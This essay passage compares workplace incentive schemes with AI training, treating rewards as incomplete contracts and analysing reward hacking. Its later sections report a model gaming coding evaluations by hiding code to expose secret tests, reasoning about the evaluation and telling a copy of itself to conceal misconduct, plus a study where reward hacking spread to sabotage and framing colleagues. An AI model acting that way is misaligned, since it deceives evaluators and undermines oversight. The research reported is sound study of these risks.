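Even if a company keeps its word, a supervisor may judge badly, and the most common failing is leniency. James Medoff and Katharine Abraham's *Experience, Performance, and Earnings* (1980) found that at one of the large American companies it covered, about 95% of managers received one of the top two of four grades. The New Teacher Project's *The Widget Effect* (2009) found that in American school districts that rated teachers only satisfactory or unsatisfactory, more than 99% were rated satisfactory. A bonus based on such ratings would hardly reward anybody for working harder.

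Lincoln prevents this by requiring ratings to average 100, so a supervisor who gives one worker 110 must take ten points from others. A group of excellent workers gets the same average as a group of poor ones, and each worker gains when a colleague does badly. The rule doesn't make the ratings fair. An accounts clerk whom Sharplin and colleagues quote lost points for absences caused by a bad back, and critics on job sites complain that supervisors play favourites.

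Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul measured favouritism on a British fruit farm in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (2009). When the farm paid managers a fixed wage, they helped the pickers they had social ties with, regardless of ability. After it began paying managers a bonus for their pickers' productivity, they helped the most able pickers instead. Paying managers for a measured result can therefore improve their judgement, if the employer can measure what it wants.

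Workers may also spend their time pleasing the person who rates them. In an experiment with local civil servants in China, Alain de Janvry and colleagues told some which of their two supervisors would evaluate them and left others unsure. Their *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2023) reports that those who knew shifted effort towards the tasks this supervisor cared about and could see, and that those who did not know performed better overall. Baker and colleagues had similarly suggested that universities deciding promotions combine the opinions of several senior academics with different biases and keep their names confidential.

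Judgement also gets harder as an organisation grows. Baker and colleagues describe a composite of real law firms, whose three founders at first divided the profits as they saw fit. They knew everybody's work and could usually persuade an unhappy partner to accept the split. After the firm had expanded into many kinds of law, a committee took over, and partners complained that it knew too little to judge them. The committee began to consider billable hours and fees collected but refused to publish fixed weights, fearing that partners would do whatever the formula rewarded.

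### The case for trusting professionals

Doctors, teachers and civil servants do much of their work where no supervisor can watch, so their employers rely on professional norms, the standards that people learn in training and that colleagues expect them to keep. The philosopher Onora O'Neill defended these norms in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that governments choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and that meeting them leaves professionals less time and freedom to do their jobs properly. She wanted to keep accountability, but with institutions governing themselves within a framework of reporting, and people with enough time and knowledge judging their work independently. Such judgement differs from the checking of paperwork that Power described in the audit society.

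In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller criticises the belief that numbers can replace professional judgement and that attaching rewards to them is the best way to motivate people. He thinks measurement works best when professionals themselves use the figures to find and fix problems. One of his examples is a programme in Michigan that gave intensive-care staff a short checklist for inserting catheters and reported infection rates back to them. Peter Pronovost and colleagues found in 2006 that the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within a year and a half. During a later English programme modelled on it, infections also fell in units that had not yet joined, so the method may explain only part of the improvement.

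Julian Le Grand, an economist who advised the British government, raised an objection in *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (2003). He called public-spirited people "knights" and self-interested people "knaves". A policy that assumes everyone is a knight lets knaves neglect patients and pupils without penalty, while one that assumes everyone is a knave may crowd out the knights' sense of duty. Le Grand therefore wanted rewards that would lead both groups to do the same thing. O'Neill and Muller can accept much of this, but such rewards need a measure that knaves can't easily game, and Muller doubts that one exists for most professional work.

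### Civil servants in Nigeria and Pakistan

Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied more than 4,700 Nigerian government projects, such as wells and small dams, in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018). Independent engineers had checked how much of each project was complete. Completion rates were 18% higher in organisations that gave staff one standard deviation more autonomy, and 14% lower in those that used one standard deviation more incentives and monitoring. Rasul and Rogger suspect that the incentives rewarded the wrong tasks or encouraged staff to lobby their superiors. However, these practices were not assigned at random, and organisations with weak staff may have monitored them more.

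A randomised experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, gives firmer evidence. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, covers 600 officials who bought everyday supplies, such as paper, for government offices. The researchers gave some officials more autonomy, including more petty cash and a limit on the documents that government auditors could demand. Others could earn a bonus for good purchasing. Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality.

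The bonus had little effect, except where auditors approved purchases promptly. Autonomy helped most where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Freeing officials from a monitor therefore helps most when the monitor is a bigger problem than the officials, which may also explain part of the Nigerian result. The experiment does not show that officials would buy equally well if nobody checked their prices.

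### When trust failed

A charity in rural Rajasthan, India, ran small one-teacher schools whose teachers were often absent. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan describe a remedy in *Incentives Work* (2012). The charity gave 57 schools cameras that stamped each picture with the date and time, and a pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day. Pay rose with the number of days the photographs confirmed. Teacher absence was 21%, compared with 42% in similar schools without cameras, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. When present, teachers in the camera schools taught no less than those in the other schools.

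The photographs were hard to fake, and teachers had to be present for children to learn from them. A similar scheme for nurses in the same district failed even though the attendance records were sound. Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster report in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008) that attendance improved at first. But the scheme, which had removed the nurses' discretion, left local health officials free to excuse absences. They excused more and more, and after 16 months the scheme had no effect.

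A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that about 30 to 35 more babies had died after heart surgery in Bristol, England, between 1991 and 1995 than expected at a typical unit. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, had collected figures and warned colleagues for years. The inquiry described a "club culture" among senior doctors, and neither the hospital nor the government had clear responsibility for checking the quality of surgery.

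The inquiry concluded that most of the staff were dedicated and well motivated, so Le Grand's knaves are not the explanation. Surgeons could sincerely believe that their patients were unusually ill or that their results would improve with practice. Loyalty to colleagues, itself a professional norm, made it harder to challenge them. Even a well-motivated surgeon needs figures that allow for how ill the patients were to know how his results compare with those of other hospitals.

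### Where judgement works best

For *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Dan Honig compiled ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies to study when agencies should let their staff abroad decide for themselves. This freedom helped most in unstable countries and in projects whose results were hard to check, such as reforming a ministry. Where head office could check the results, as with building a road, tight control did about as well or better. The ratings came mostly from the agencies' own evaluations, which is a weakness, but comparing each agency's projects across countries removes differences in how generously agencies rate their own work.

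Honig's distinction also applies within a single job. The helpline can record attendance by machine, because logging is cheap and advisers can't help callers when they are absent. A supervisor should judge the notes, provided she reads them and has no reason to favour the adviser who wrote them. If she manages 200 people, or the company expects to sell the helpline next year, advisers will have little reason to trust her judgement or the promised bonus, and a flat wage may be safer.

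The company should also keep telephoning a random sample of customers, even if it trusts its advisers completely, and make someone outside the team responsible for acting on the answers. According to the inquiry, Bristol was "awash with data" that could have raised questions from the late 1980s.

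## What carries over to the training of AI systems

Developers train AI systems with numerical rewards, and some of the results look much like gaming by people. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer a question in many ways, each with some probability. The developer scores many of its answers and adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from a reward function, which may be a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

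Developers usually also limit how far the scores can pull the model from its starting point, so that it keeps writing fluently. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Here β sets how tightly the developer holds the model to its starting point. In the paper's example, β is 1 and the model starts out giving a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the slanted answer earns a reward of 1 and the neutral one a reward of 2, the neutral share rises to 23%. If the rewards are 0 and 3, it rises to 69%.

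In contract theory terms, the developer is the principal, the model is the agent, the reward function is the contract and the score is the measure. The reward strength, 1/β, corresponds to incentive strength. Any test of the same goal that the developer does not train on can serve as an audit measure.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People hardly ever write one, because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot check every term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for the same reasons. They cite an OpenAI experiment in which a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. They call such errors in reward functions "routine,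 predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want developers to expect them when designing rewards.

Under the multitask model, a developer who can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for being courteous to other drivers, may do best to reward speed less strongly than they could.

They also explain why people cope with incomplete contracts better than machines do. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and there is a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid the same way would walk around it, because she knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. These penalties work as unwritten terms of her contract.

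Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that developers can transfer outside penalties such as fines to machines. They propose building systems that predict which actions a community would condemn and score those actions lower. A fixed list of values would not be enough, since a robot carrying boxes may be right to break a vase in its path if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people condemn, so the prediction is probably easier than it was in 2018, but making it affect what the model does is the harder part.

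### What the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a reward covers only some of the things that people value. Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, the system might move through these states:

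| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward keeps rising, while the total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the reward worked well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimizing an incomplete reward reaches a stable state, everything the reward omits ends at its lowest possible level. This can be harmless if that level is tolerable. The damage has no limit when the omitted things can fall very far and further gains in the rewarded ones are worth less and less. The proof assumes that more of one thing always leaves less room for the others. Human agents sometimes escape this tradeoff. In India, pupils improved in science even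 though their teachers earned bonuses only for mathematics and language.

One remedy in the model is to keep the system from changing anything the reward omits, which is difficult when nobody can list all of those things. Another is to keep revising the reward. At each step the designers reward whatever matters most at the time, and change the reward before the value starts to fall. In the example, they would have to step in when all four numbers reached 5. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react, does not waste resources, and does not prevent them from changing its reward.

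### An index of distortion

In the preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model directly to language models. Reward hacking is the usual term for gaming by an AI system. They start from five axioms: the quality of an answer has several dimensions; any evaluation captures only some of them; training changes what the model does; the model has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the dimensions; and tools such as a web browser or a code editor add new dimensions, including some for pairs of tools that interact.

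From the first four axioms, they prove that the model puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation does not cover. They also define a distortion index for each quality:

- if the evaluation scores it, index = λ × (its weight in the reward ÷ its true value) + (1 − λ)
- if the evaluation does not score it, index = 1 − λ

Here λ is the extent to which the score drives the model's behaviour, and the rest reflects goals that it has already absorbed. Suppose three qualities have a true value of 1 each, λ is 1/2, the model has 12 units of effort, and the quality achieved is the square root of the effort. The best division would be 4 units each. The model does this instead:

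| Quality | Weight in the reward | Index | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Pleasant tone | 3 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Admitting doubt | not scored | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer can often calculate what its reward function responds to before releasing the model, whereas an employer seldom knows this about a pay scheme. The index shows which qualities the reward favours relative to others, so the developer has to compare all of them. Wang and Huang go too far when they claim that an index above 1 always means too much effort. Accuracy has an index of 1.1 here and still gets less than its 4 units of effort, because tone attracts so much more.

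Wang and Huang also argue that gaming must get worse as models gain tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools bring 10 + 45 = 55 qualities and 20 tools bring 20 + 190 = 210. A developer who can run three checks per tool covers 55% of the qualities with 10 tools and 29% with 20. One good test of the final result might cover many qualities together. Wang and Huang reply that a single score loses most of the information. Their reply is weak, because the total value to the principal is also a single number in their model. Baker's geometry shows that a single score works perfectly if it points in the same direction as the value, so the number of checks matters less than their direction.

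### Is effort fixed?

Wang and Huang's most doubtful assumption is that the budget of effort is fixed. This describes a single answer fairly well, since developers limit how much computing a model may use on each one. But they can raise the limit, much as a medical practice with more money can hire another nurse. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a related model in which a larger budget scales up the whole output but does not widen the choice of mixtures that a designer can get from the system. If that is right, more computing improves the neglected part of an answer without correcting the imbalance. The paper also shows that a designer can sometimes do better by giving several copies of the model different rewards and combining their answers.

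The assumption of a budget is harder to defend over a whole course of training, because a model that learns to reason better may do both scored and unscored work better with the same amount of computing. Wang and Huang accept that links between qualities reduce the distortion, but say that some remains unless the links are perfect.

Some reward hacking has little to do with how a model divides its effort. A model that finds the expected answer in a hidden file has skipped the work altogether. Baker's incentive model fits such cases better, because its agent can put too much effort into a bad measure even without a fixed budget of effort. Wang and Huang have not yet run experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more tools and testing whether its unscored qualities get worse. This would be a fair test of their main prediction.

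### Evidence from recent models

Flattery and padded answers fit the multitask model, and Wang and Huang explain both as qualities that rewards overvalue. But researchers had documented both behaviors before the index existed, so neither is a test of the index. There is stronger evidence that models game the scoring itself.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

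METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
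|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the longest tasks, and METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons near 270 hours. Even the lowest figure could be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not cheated, or too high, because METR could mark down only the cheating it noticed. An evaluator who read the scores without checking how the model got them would have made an estimate more than twenty times the lowest figure.

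METR's observations of a model cheating are good evidence that AI developers need audit measures. They are weaker evidence about what causes the cheating, since METR observed the model after training and thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

The evaluation also had a weakness found in audits where the auditor depends on the audited firm. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

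OpenAI gave METR access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR praises OpenAI for not training the model on this text. If the developer rewarded a harmless-looking chain of thought, the model could learn to hide its intentions, and an audit measure would become another target. METR therefore thinks that finding open cheating and concealment suggests OpenAI could also catch something worse, whereas a future model that seemed much better behaved might have learned to avoid detection. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation itself, an ability that a deception like Volkswagen's would need.

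### No wage and no other job

A model has no other job to turn to and needs no compensation for bad luck, so training has no participation constraint and no risk to share. This removes one of the main reasons to keep incentives weak. Luck in the scores still matters, because training reinforces lucky answers as well as good ones.

Strong rewards amplify any flaw in the scoring, which gives developers another reason for restraint. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward. They prove that the best capped reward gives the full amount to every answer above a certain quality and nothing to those below it. In Levin's analysis, the best promise to an employee had the same all-or-nothing form, also because the size of the bonus was limited. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the developer knows what users really want, so it does not show how to write a reward without loopholes, though the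 cap did reduce reward hacking in their experiments.

Models earn no wage, which also makes it doubtful that promises can motivate them. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks and found that adding incentive language to the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The extra resources probably improved the models' ability rather than their motivation. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect of the wording.

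Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about such tools. They consider systems in which one model assigns tasks to others. Their case that hidden information arises in these systems is convincing, since each model has access to material that the supervising model does not. They recommend economists' remedies, including rewards and penalties, but a reward works only if the agent wants it.

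### Reward as a shaper of habits

An employer's contract motivates a person who already has wishes, whereas training helps to create whatever wishes or habits a model has. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference but argue that a conflict of interest can still arise, because a model trained on a flawed reward may end up with aims its developer does not share.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner drew a stronger conclusion, that training should not be expected to produce "reward optimizers". He defined these as systems that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward. Turner argued that the reward changes the model's parameters so that it repeats whatever it was doing when the reward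 came, and that this process doesn't require the model to pursue the reward itself. He later added that the essay covers only training methods in which the system learns directly from the rewards it receives without modelling its surroundings.

Some critics reply that this argument leaves out today's language models, and that reward hacking shows these models do seek reward. Others accept much of it but distinguish what the training procedure maximises from what the trained model pursues.

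A model that exploits tests may be repeating what training rewarded, much as advisers may keep hanging up early after the company drops the bonus that encouraged it. Or it may have worked out that it is being scored and be trying to please the scorer. Reward hacking alone does not show which explanation is right. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in an evaluation that could not change its settings, which fits a learned habit, but it had also reasoned about how the evaluation worked. In either case, removing a bad reward stops further damage, but developers still have to train away what the model has already learned.

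### Stronger pressure, fewer restraints

Training can also put much more pressure on a measure than any pay scheme does. Suppose a model uses a trick in one answer out of a thousand, and the trick scores one point more than honest work. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a reward strength of 1 raises the trick's share of answers to about 0.3%, a strength of 5 to 13%, and a strength of 10 to 96%. An adviser who found such a trick would still have to decide to use it, and might worry about her conscience or her colleagues, whereas training can reinforce the trick without anyone deciding to use it. But training can do this only if the model happens to try the trick.

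The extremal variant of Goodhart's law is a greater danger in AI training, because training can push a model far beyond the range in which anyone checked the measure.

The restraints that discourage people from gaming metrics are also weaker for models. Courts cannot fine a model, and a model has no career to protect. Colleagues sometimes speak out, like the constable who told Parliament that English police downgraded offences, but a copy of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent colleague. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

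Developers have some advantages over employers. They can run the same task a hundred times, change one word of the instructions and compare the results. An employer cannot do this with an adviser, who would remember the earlier attempts. Developers can also record everything a model writes. Rauba and colleagues point out that inspection has limits. Nobody can yet read a model's reasoning reliably from its internal settings, and the explanation it gives may differ from how it reached its answer.

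### When developers permit cheating

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a list of these behaviors that includes sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* quotes the company's view that the effect went "surprisingly far".

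When the researchers then changed the training instructions to present cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, according to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a reader's summary of the study. Strict prohibitions had the opposite effect, The Decoder reports. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats against instructions learns to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, and that permission breaks the association.

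The summary also lists three reasons for caution: the models did not discover the tricks unaided, the tricks were easy to detect, and the models may have known that some tests were artificial. Anthropic adds in its notes on the technique, known as inoculation prompting, that developers may find it hard to predict which wording will work and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

The result resembles crowding-out in that the consequences depended on more than the size of the reward or penalty. In Haifa, the fine seems to have changed what lateness meant to parents, and in Anthropic's study the instructions changed what cheating meant in training.

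The fine made lateness more common, whereas Anthropic's permission left cheating as common as before but stopped it from spreading to other behaviour. A closer human comparison would be two advisers who log false calls, one against the rules and one on her manager's instructions. The first goes on to lie to customers and colleagues, and the second does not. The crowding-out experiments did not look for this kind of spread, so they cannot show whether people respond in the same way.
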